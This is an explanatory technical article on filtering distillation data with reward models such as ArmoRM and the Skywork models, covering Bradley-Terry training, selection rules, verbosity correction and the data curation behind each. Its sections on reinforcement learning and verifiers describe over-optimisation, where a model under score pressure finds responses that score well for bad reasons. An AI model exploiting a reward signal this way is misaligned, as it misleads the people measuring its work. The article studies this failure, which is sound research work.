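# Reward-model scoring as a filter for distillation data: how it works and where it fails

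## What it means to filter distillation data with a reward model

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Reward-model filtering selects which of the teacher's responses to use. The teacher writes several responses to each prompt in a large collection, and a separate model, the reward model, scores each response by estimating how well people would like it. The developers keep the high-scoring responses, discard the rest, and train the student to reproduce what they kept. Developers filter the responses because their quality varies, and a teacher given the same prompt twice may produce a clear answer once and a muddled one the next time.

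### Distillation by supervised fine-tuning

Training on whole texts from a teacher goes back to machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained a large translation network, ran it over the training sentences, and trained a much smaller network on its translations. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. One of their variants already included a filter of sorts. For each sentence, it kept whichever of the teacher's 35 candidate translations was closest to a human translation, as measured by BLEU, a score of overlapping words and phrases.

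The term "distillation" is used more loosely for chat models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after pretraining, Lambert describes it as training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. The datasets have grown quickly, from 52,000 prompts in Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to around a million or more in each of the later Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 collections.

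The training step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and responses $y$, SFT adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to the response. That log-probability is a sum over the tokens of the response (words or pieces of words), so every token in a training example pulls on the student, including the greeting, the layout and any mistakes.

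Some recent pipelines instead use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher's token probabilities provide the training signal. These pipelines have no fixed set of teacher responses, so the kind of filter described here does not apply.

### How a reward model learns its score

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with a small linear layer. The new layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number, $r(x,y)$, instead of next-token probabilities. Publicly available examples include ArmoRM and the Skywork reward models.

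The training data are mostly preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label marking one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The labels come from people or, more cheaply, from another language model. To turn pairs into a score, developers borrow a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to

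$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The score difference is thus the log-odds of preference. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

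averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes an influential version of the recipe. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded every possible pair of responses, or 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the pairs are fairly noisy.

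The training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. OpenAI had to shift the InstructGPT scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Each preference label also records which response won but not by how much. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that two responses rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two rated 2 and 3, so they trained ArmoRM on the ratings themselves.

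### From prompts to a training set

The developers first collect prompts, often from an existing instruction dataset. They sample several responses to each prompt from the teacher, at a temperature (a setting for how much the sampling varies) high enough that the responses differ. The reward model scores each response together with its prompt, and the developers apply a selection rule to choose which responses to keep. The student then trains on the selected responses by ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

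Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a simple version of this filter in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. Their teacher, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, wrote five responses to each instruction at temperature 0.8. They scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM, then saved the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each instruction in two separate datasets. Students trained on the two datasets therefore differ only in whether they learned from the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring responses.

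When a model is fine-tuned on its own best responses, the same procedure is called rejection sampling. Distillation differs only in that the responses come from another model. Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with no canonical implementation.

Most of the freedom lies in the selection rule. Write $r_{ij}$ for the score of the $j$-th response to prompt $i$.

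- Best-of-n selection keeps, for each prompt, the response with the highest $r_{ij}$ among its $n$ samples.
- A threshold filter keeps every response with $r_{ij} > \tau$ for some fixed cutoff $\tau$, whatever the prompt.
- A top-fraction rule sorts the scores of the whole pool and keeps, say, the best quarter.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a teacher writes four responses to each of three prompts, and a reward model assigns these scores:

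| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Best-of-4 keeps | Threshold of 1.0 keeps | Top quarter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 |
| Write a short poem about rain | 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| Prove that there are infinitely many primes | −0.1, −0.6, −0.9, −1.5 | −0.1 | none | none |

Best-of-4 gives the student one example of each task, including a proof that scored poorly. The threshold gives it three sentences about Canberra and one poem. Keeping the top quarter gives it three responses, as many as best-of-4, but all of them are about Canberra. A top fraction is a threshold whose value depends on the scores in the pool, and here any cutoff between 1.2 and 1.8 would have selected the same three responses.

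Lambert gives a larger example with five prompts and four responses to each. Selecting the five highest-scoring responses overall takes two from one prompt and none from another, whereas best-of-n would take one from each.

The rules also turn a probabilistic prediction into a yes-or-no decision. In the table, the highest-scoring answer about Canberra leads the next by 0.2, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 55% chance that a judge would prefer it, but best-of-4 still keeps the first and deletes the second. Best-of-4 compares only responses to the same prompt, as the training loss did, whereas filtering by a threshold or a top fraction also relies on scores being comparable across prompts.

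### Verifiers, judges and reinforcement learning

A verifier checks a response against a known answer or a test, such as running a program to see whether it gives the right output. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) describes the standard way to distil reasoning models as sampling from the finished teacher, keeping the correct solutions and running SFT on them. This filter uses no learned preferences, but it can't be applied to tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a poem. A verifier also checks only the part of a response that its test covers. In one coding task, Tiwari and colleagues found a response of 6,945 tokens that contained a correct function followed by unrelated Android code. It passed because the verifier extracted and ran only the Python block, but SFT would have trained the student on the whole text. Another response to the same prompt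 solved the task in 114 tokens. A reward model scores the full text and could in principle give the longer response a lower score, but it isn't guaranteed to detect whether the function works.

The word "verifier" sometimes also refers to outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution is correct. Their predictions can be wrong in ways that a test run cannot.

A prompted language-model judge is an ordinary chat model with written instructions for grading. In a well-known example from the MT-Bench evaluation, which Lambert reproduces, the model receives a question and two answers, with instructions to compare them on qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, to avoid favouring length or position, and to give a verdict of A, B or tie. A developer can change these criteria in a minute by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria are stored in its weights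 and can only be changed by retraining.

Judges and reward models overlap, because developers also train language models specifically to judge. How these generative reward models compare with ordinary ones depends on the task. Lambert reports that they tend to do worse on reward-model benchmarks. *RRC* (2026) reports that they do better at ranking when both kinds train on the same preference data, but bring only marginal gains in reinforcement learning when they have to supply a numerical score. The paper attributes this to the score coming from the probability of a verdict token, which tends to be close to 0 or 1 once the model has reasoned its way to a verdict. If that is right, generative reward models should suit best-of-n selection, which needs only an order, better than a threshold, which needs a graded number.

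Reinforcement learning uses the very same reward model in a different way. For InstructGPT, OpenAI let the model write a response, scored it, adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses likelier, and repeated this on new prompts. Leaving aside an optional term for retaining pretraining skills, the objective was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

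where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ its starting point. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the start. OpenAI added it against over-optimisation: a model under steady pressure to raise its score will eventually find responses that score well for bad reasons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the truth and much smaller ones, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, as the imperfect proxies. Past a certain amount of optimisation, true performance can level off or fall.

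A filter applies the score once, to text that already exists. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes that in SFT the training distribution is independent of the current model. The student therefore cannot drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, and the worst the filter can do is pick the most overrated of the teacher's responses. This reduces the risk of overoptimization but does not remove it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relationship between proxy and true scores for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, so sampling a very large number of responses $n$ per prompt brings back some of the risk.

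The algebra links the two methods as well. Let $R$ be 1 for a response that the filter keeps and 0 for one that it discards. Reinforcement learning would maximise the average of $R$ over the student's own responses. Provided that the teacher gives some probability to everything the student might write, that average equals an average over teacher responses, each weighted by the ratio $u = p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_T(y\mid x)$ of student to teacher probability. Because $u \ge 1 + \log u$,

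$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}[uR] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[R\,(1 + \log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \log p_T(y\mid x))\big].$$

Only the middle term on the right depends on the student, and it is the SFT objective on the kept responses. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives this proof for a reward that picks out a single target answer, and the same steps work for any rule that keeps some responses and drops others. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the reward, but the procedure never measures how far above that bound the student's own responses score. It also discards whatever the student could have learned from the rejected responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) presents this as a trade for stability, because without negative examples the objective has an upper bound and training does not diverge.

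Using the score only once makes faults in the reward model harder to detect. OpenAI's procedure allows for collecting new comparisons on the latest model and training a new reward model on them, which can expose a fault in the old reward model that the latest model has begun to exploit. Filtering a dataset once includes no such check. If the top-scoring proof in the table above contains a false step and the runner-up is sound, the false step goes into the dataset, and every student trained on that dataset is trained to reproduce it.

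### What reaches the student

The student's loss does not include the reward model's score. The student trains on a response that barely passed the filter in the same way as on one that scored far higher, and nothing in the data marks which quality got a response through. If a reward model favours a certain layout as well as accuracy, the student gets examples with more of both and learns to produce both. The central question is therefore whether the kept responses are better in ways that make a better student, and whether they also carry the reward model's errors.

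A filter can improve a student overall and still let through errors that harm it. In *What to Practice and What to Trust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image-generation students on a teacher's pictures for the same 1,000 prompts. One group learned from the teacher's first attempt at each prompt, the other from the first attempt that passed an automatic checker. Checking raised the students' score on held-out prompts from 84.8 to 90.5, above the teacher's own single-attempt score of 85.4. But the checker judged positions by comparing the centres of boxes around the objects, so it accepted pictures in which an object meant to be "on top of" another floated above it. When the team replaced sound targets with these false passes until they made up 9.8% of the training set, the students' accuracy on physical contact fell by 13.8 points. This checker is cruder than a reward model, and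 the effects may differ in size for text, but the same design can be used there because it holds the prompts fixed and varies only what the filter lets through.

For text, there are several kinds of evidence. Technical reports document where developers use a score in their pipelines, but when a pipeline changes many things together, the result can't be attributed to the filter. Theoretical work derives how selecting by an imperfect score changes a dataset, under assumptions that real scores may not meet. Fine-tuning experiments compare the students directly, though the comparison depends heavily on the control. Lambert recommends pairing each reward-selected run with one on randomly selected responses; if the reward-selected run does no better, either the reward model or the pool of samples has given no useful signal. Other experiments test the reward model alone, without training a student,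 by altering one property of a response, such as its length, and recording how the score changes. To link a faulty score to a faulty student, researchers have to trace a particular error through the data, or correct the score and train again.

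## How ArmoRM and the Skywork reward models compute a score

ArmoRM and the Skywork models both take a prompt and a response and return one number. ArmoRM predicts how raters would grade the response on 19 separate scales, then combines the predictions with weights that depend on the prompt. The Skywork models are ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models that produce the score directly, without intermediate ratings. Their developers put most of their effort into choosing which preference pairs to train on.

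### ArmoRM's 19 ratings

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM from an existing reward model, a version of Llama-3 8B trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model card, Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, identifies this earlier model as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The team froze this backbone and added a linear layer that predicts ratings and a gating network that determines how much each rating counts. They trained only these two additions, which together have about 6.4 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the backbone's 8 billion. If the backbone's output doesn't reflect some difference between two responses, neither addition can recover it.

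The backbone processes the prompt $x$ followed by the response $y$ and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers at the last token, $f(x\oplus y)$. The linear layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to give 19 predicted ratings, one per objective. Wang and colleagues fitted $W$ by regression, minimising the squared distance between the predictions and the ratings $r^{\text{data}}$ in the training data:

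$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^{\top} f(x\oplus y) - r^{\text{data}}\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Because the backbone was fixed, they could save its output vectors once and solve the regression on an ordinary CPU. The ratings came from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
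| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own (shares UltraFeedback's instruction following) |

The datasets use different scales. HelpSteer ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, while BeaverTails only marks a response as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues rescaled everything to lie between 0 and 1. They kept similar objectives separate because 200 people in the United States had rated HelpSteer under one set of rules and GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback under another. ArmoRM therefore predicts two helpfulness ratings, one based on HelpSteer's rules and one based on UltraFeedback's.

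No response in the merged data has all 19 ratings, and the regression skips the missing ones. Because the backbone is frozen, each objective's weights are fit only to the responses rated on that objective. The code-style weights, for example, are fit only to answers to coding tasks, but ArmoRM also uses them to compute a code-style score for a poem, and that score is an extrapolation.

### Weighting the ratings by prompt

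A filter needs one number per response, so ArmoRM has to combine the 19 ratings. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights would be too rigid, because safety should count heavily for a prompt that could elicit a dangerous answer and hardly at all for an algebra question. They use a gating network to set the weights from $f(x)$, the backbone's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. The backbone already computes this state when scoring the response, so the gate adds almost no computation. The gate is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. A final softmax makes its outputs $g_1,\dots,g_{19}$ non-negative and ensures they sum to 1.

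The gate learned from preference pairs instead of ratings. With the backbone and the linear layer both frozen, Wang and colleagues trained it on ten preference datasets with a slightly modified Bradley-Terry loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $R$ is the final score and $\beta$ a single learned number, initially 100. The multiplier is there for a practical reason. A weighted average of ratings between 0 and 1 can differ only slightly between two decent responses, and without $\beta$ the loss would treat almost every pair as a near tie. But the score that ArmoRM reports is $R$, without the multiplier. A gap of 0.02 would be log-odds of 2 at the starting value of $\beta$, or an 88% chance of preference. Anyone who put the same gap into the plain Bradley-Terry formula would get 50.5%.

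ArmoRM's gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so best-of-n selection compares responses under the same weights. A threshold filter, however, compares scores across prompts, and the weights differ from prompt to prompt. The ratings that ArmoRM combines have an absolute scale, unlike the scores from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But the gate was trained only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so nothing in its training ensures that a cutoff of 0.15 is equally demanding for a maths question and a request for advice.

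### The verbosity correction

Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. Responses that ArmoRM predicted to be wordy also tended to get high predictions for helpfulness, correctness and other objectives. The gate's weights can't be negative, so if all the ratings rise with verbosity, their weighted average does too. Wang and colleagues therefore had to deal with length before combining the ratings.

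They therefore subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each objective:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \operatorname{Corr}_{\mathcal{D}}(r_i', r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0 .$$

Here $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is the HelpSteer verbosity objective and $\mathcal{D}$ is a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. For the familiar Pearson correlation, the right penalty would be the slope of a regression line, $\lambda_i = \operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})/\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})$. Wang and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the values and has no such formula, so the penalty has to be found numerically. The final score is the gated sum of the corrected ratings:

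$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i' .$$

In an invented example with two objectives, someone asks how to reset a router, and the gate assigns weights of 0.6 to helpfulness and 0.4 to correctness. The penalties are 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.25 for correctness. One response gives the instructions in three sentences, and the other gives the same instructions plus some background on routers.

| | Short response | Long response |
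|---|---|---|
| Predicted helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Predicted correctness | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Predicted verbosity | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Score without the correction | 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.740 | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.808 |
| Corrected helpfulness | 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.550 | 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.450 |
| Corrected correctness | 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.725 | 0.82 − 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.645 |
| Final score | 0.6 × 0.550 + 0.4 × 0.725 = **0.620** | 0.6 × 0.450 + 0.4 × 0.645 = **0.528** |

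The correction reverses the order, so best-of-2 selection would now keep the short response. Multiplying out the formula gives the same scores in one step: 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × correctness − 0.4 × verbosity. The 0.4 on verbosity comes from 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25. The $\lambda_i$ are the same for every prompt, but the total penalty on verbosity changes with the gate's weights.

The correction removes the ratings' correlation with the model's own predicted verbosity rating, which is related to word count but isn't the same thing. It does so only across UltraFeedback as a whole, so corrected ratings could still rise with verbosity on some kinds of prompt and fall on others, and a developer's own prompts may have a different mix. Only tests on altered or corrected data can show whether the correction is enough.

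### Skywork-Reward: one output and 80,000 pairs

The company Skywork AI released its first reward models in September 2024. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe two of them, which they built from the chat models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it. They gave each the usual single-output scoring layer and fine-tuned the result for two passes over the preference data. The score is

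$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y) + b,$$

where $h$ is the state at the last token after the final layer, $w$ is one vector of weights and $b$ a constant, which may be zero. ArmoRM has 19 such vectors and a gate to combine them.

Liu and colleagues used the plain Bradley-Terry loss for training, after trying seven alternatives on the 27B model. The table below lists the losses, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ is the predicted chance that a judge prefers the chosen response. The last column is the average on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a reward model scores the chosen response higher.

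| Loss | Formula | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ | 93.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature $T$ | $-\log \sigma(\Delta/T)$ | 93.7 |
| Focal | $-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$ | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | $-(1-2\max(p-0.5,\,0))^{\gamma}\log p$ | 93.4 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\ m-\Delta)$ | 93.3 |
| Tempered log, with $t<0$ | $-\frac{1}{1-t}\,(p^{1-t}-1)$ | 92.9 |
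| Margin mean squared error | $(\Delta-m)^2$ | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log(1-\sigma(r_r))$ | 87.6 |

The top five loss functions are within half a point of each other, too close to rank with any confidence. Cross-entropy does clearly worse, perhaps because it pushes every chosen response's score $r_c$ up and every rejected response's score $r_r$ down separately, whereas the other losses depend only on the gap between the two scores. A preference label only records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and the rejected answer to an easy question may be better than the chosen answer to a hard one. Most of the drop in accuracy was on ordinary chat, where the average fell from 95.8 to 74.9.

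The Bradley-Terry loss used to train Skywork models only compares responses to the same prompt. A threshold filter relies on scores for different prompts being on the same scale, but any such agreement is a by-product of training.

Liu and colleagues spent more effort on the data, cutting about 378,000 public preference pairs to 81,973. Roughly 73% of the final set comes from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and ArmoRM scores determined which response was labelled as chosen. Liu and colleagues kept the top 30% of the Magpie pairs on maths and on coding, and the top 10% of everything else. As a result, half of those pairs are about maths and only 1.3% are creative writing, so a developer who uses the model to filter poems or stories is relying on a small part of its training data.

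The remaining pairs came from three sources. HelpSteer2 supplied 7,221 pairs with human labels. OffsetBias supplied 8,504 pairs in which the rejected response is well written but contains a specific error, to discourage judging by appearance. The other 6,709 came from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, where the preferred response is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it isn't. When Liu and colleagues trained on all of the adversarial safety pairs, the model's general judgement worsened more than its safety improved. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere.

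Models trained on the smaller set scored slightly higher on RewardBench than those trained on the full 378,000 pairs, by 0.7 points for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 27B. But Liu and colleagues had also used RewardBench to compare loss functions, and they acknowledge that high scores on it might reflect overfitting. The RewardBench team also told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts seemed to overlap with the test set. Liu and colleagues removed these prompts and retrained the models, and the average scores rose by about half a point. The retrained models are labeled v0.2.

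### Skywork-Reward-V2: 26 million pairs

Skywork released a second generation of its reward models on 4 July 2025 and announced it the next day (Skywork, 2025). The new models kept the same scoring method, with one output and the Bradley-Terry loss, but were trained on different data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They trained seven models on these pairs, built on Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion). An eighth, experimental model uses the same 8B Llama base and more data.

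The selection had two stages. The first ran for eight rounds, covered fewer than a million pairs and involved people throughout. A language model first described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need and how to judge it. Human annotators then checked a portion of the pairs against these notes. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code executed. They could also consult chat models, but they made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call these human-verified labels gold, and the labels that language models gave the other pairs silver.

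Each round started by training a reward model on the silver pairs and testing it on the gold ones. The next step was to find more pairs like the ones it had trouble with. For each gold pair, let $p$ be the probability that the current reward model assigns to the human's choice. The procedure then retrieves from the unchecked pool the $k$ pairs most similar in prompt and description, where

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8\,(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

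The pipeline retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the reward model ordered wrongly, four for each it ordered correctly with 60% confidence, and one for each it ordered correctly with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold examples in the prompt, and their combined votes became new silver labels. This focus on the reward model's errors is nearly the opposite of the first generation's treatment of safety data, which kept only the pairs the model already got right.

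The second stage processed the tens of millions of remaining pairs without human involvement. A pair kept its original label if the best reward model from the first stage gave that label a probability above 0.5, so a pair just above the threshold passed as easily as a clear one. Otherwise, language models labelled the pair, again with gold examples as guidance. A further check used a separate "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair passed if its label matched the gold model's preference and also that of either the language models or the best first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling.

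A consistency filter is good at removing random labelling mistakes but much weaker against a bias that its reward models share. If both models scored confident answers higher, the filter would be most likely to remove the pairs in which a modest answer had been preferred. Liu and colleagues accept that biases in their filtering are unavoidable, and that their annotators followed set guidelines instead of their own tastes, which may have left out minority preferences.

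Their ablations most strongly support the human part of the procedure. Starting from a reward model trained on filtered seed data, they ran variants of the first round and compared average scores across benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples improved on plain language-model filtering by 0.9 points. The information and tools given to annotators also made a large difference. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points, those who also had the written descriptions by 1.1, and those who followed the full protocol with search and other tools by 3.2. These comparisons cover only the first of the eight rounds, because each round builds on the one before and the annotation takes a long time. In a separate test on an early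 version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model.

The experimental eighth model was also trained on discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. It had the highest benchmark scores in the series. Liu and colleagues did not have the budget to check the swapped pairs thoroughly, and they caution that some may be noisy or unrepresentative.

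### What a user can inspect

For every response, ArmoRM returns the 19 predicted ratings and the gate's weights along with the final score. The matrix that corrects for verbosity is public, so a user can multiply these together to reproduce the reported score, apart from rounding. ArmoRM was designed to allow this so that users can see what drives a score. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user who finds that 60% of a score comes from length and 40% from helpfulness could change the weights to fix the problem.

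The demonstration in ArmoRM's model card suggests some caution about the objectives' labels. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a bare list that includes "Stunning" twice. On HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, ArmoRM predicts 2.8 for helpfulness and 2.9 for correctness, close to the human rating of 3 for both. It predicts 1.3 for verbosity, which people rated 2. The largest coefficients in the final score are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The verbosity coefficient is negative because of the verbosity correction, but code complexity has the largest coefficient even though the prompt has nothing to do with code. The gate learned to order pairs correctly, and its training didn't require it to pick objectives whose names fit the prompt. The code-complexity output may well track something useful in ordinary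 prose, but users can't tell what from its name.

A Skywork model outputs a single number, so if a long response outscores a short one, the user can't tell from the score whether length, accuracy or layout made the difference. The first generation's training pairs are public, so a user can at least examine what the model learned from. The sample code on ArmoRM's model card cuts the input off at 4,096 tokens, whereas Skywork's V2 models were trained on inputs of up to 16,000. A filter that reuses the sample code unchanged would score a chain of reasoning longer than that limit without its ending, which often contains the answer.

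RLHFlow, the group that released ArmoRM, lists only version 0.1 of the model in its code repository, *RLHF-Reward-Modeling* (2024). A different kind of reward model, based on decision trees, followed in January 2025.

### Where in the network the preference forms

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined the inner workings of ArmoRM and the v0.2 Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Both have 32 layers. Each layer adds to a running vector, which goes to the scoring head after the last layer. The Skywork score is the product of this vector and $w$, so multiplying the vector after any earlier layer by the same $w$ shows what the score would be if the network stopped there. Nadaf did this for both responses in about 695 RewardBench pairs and recorded how far through the network the gap between their scores first reached half its final size.

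| Type of pair | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In the Skywork model, preference forms at around the 29th of 32 layers for every type of pair. In ArmoRM it forms earlier on average, and the depth varies far more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multiple objectives and its gate, but the measurement can't support the part about the gate. ArmoRM has no single $w$, so Nadaf used the plain average of its 19 rating vectors, without the gate's weights or the verbosity correction. Small final gaps may also contribute, because when the final gap is only 0.02, random variation in an early layer can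 easily reach half of it. Correctness pairs have both the smallest gap and the widest spread in depth.

Average score gaps are about 80 to 225 times larger in Skywork's units than in ArmoRM's. A cutoff chosen for one model therefore doesn't carry over to the other, and averaging the two raw scores is almost the same as using Skywork's alone.

The main finding of *reward-lens* is that attribution, a common way to identify which parts of a network matter for its output, is a poor guide to their causal effects. Attribution splits the final score into the amounts that the 64 components (an attention block and a feed-forward block in each layer) contribute directly. Patching, another common method, measures a component's causal effect by running the network on the preferred response, replacing that component's output with its output on the rejected response, and recording how much the score changes.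 The rank correlation between the two methods averaged −0.256 over three pairs for Skywork, and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest attributed contributions came from the last three feed-forward blocks (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9), while the largest patching effects came from the first two (30.3 and 11.5).

Nadaf's explanation is that the late blocks are partly redundant, so others compensate when one changes, while everything downstream depends on the early blocks. The experiment used only one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. A change of 30 is nearly five times the average gap between a good and a bad helpfulness response, which suggests that swapping an early block disrupts text processing in general, not just the part that expresses a preference. Nadaf also warns that patching can push a network into states it would never normally reach. Even so, the result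 is a good reason not to treat attribution scores as measures of causal effect.

Nadaf also compared Skywork's $w$ with directions inside the network meant to represent particular concepts. The cosine similarity with $w$ (1 would be identical and 0 unrelated) was 0.32 for verbosity, 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both are positive, so the directions probably share some common component. The verbosity figure is therefore weak evidence that the model favors long answers.

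ArmoRM's coefficients have the same limitation as attribution. They show exactly how the 19 ratings add up to the score, but not what in the response produced those ratings. For example, a high helpfulness rating might be due to length or neat formatting.

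## How published training pipelines use the score

Meta and NVIDIA used reward models to select fine-tuning data for their open chat models of 2023 and 2024. Researchers building public datasets have since adapted the method, some to choose responses and others to choose prompts. For maths and code, published pipelines often check the answer directly instead.

### History: rejection sampling at Meta, 2023–24

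Meta used best-of-n selection to train the Llama 2 chat models. For each prompt, it sampled several answers from its latest model, scored them with its best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer (*Llama 2*, 2023). Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers. The smaller models were trained on its selected answers, so for them this was distillation. Meta left studying the effect of that distillation to future work, and its description doesn't give the number of answers per prompt.

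When Meta plotted reward scores against the number of samples, the highest score kept rising from 1 to 100 samples while the median stayed flat. Meta took the gap between them as the potential gain from training on the best answer. But the gap is measured in reward-model scores, so it also grows when a larger sample contains an answer that the reward model overrates. Meta's reward models were also less accurate when two answers were similar in quality, as the best answers in a large sample often will be.

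The third round of training made the model worse at writing rhyming lines. Until then, each round had used only samples from the round before. Meta suspected that the model had forgotten the skill. It then added the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds and reported a considerable improvement, though it gave no figures. The improvement is consistent with forgetting, but the reward model may also have undervalued rhyme.

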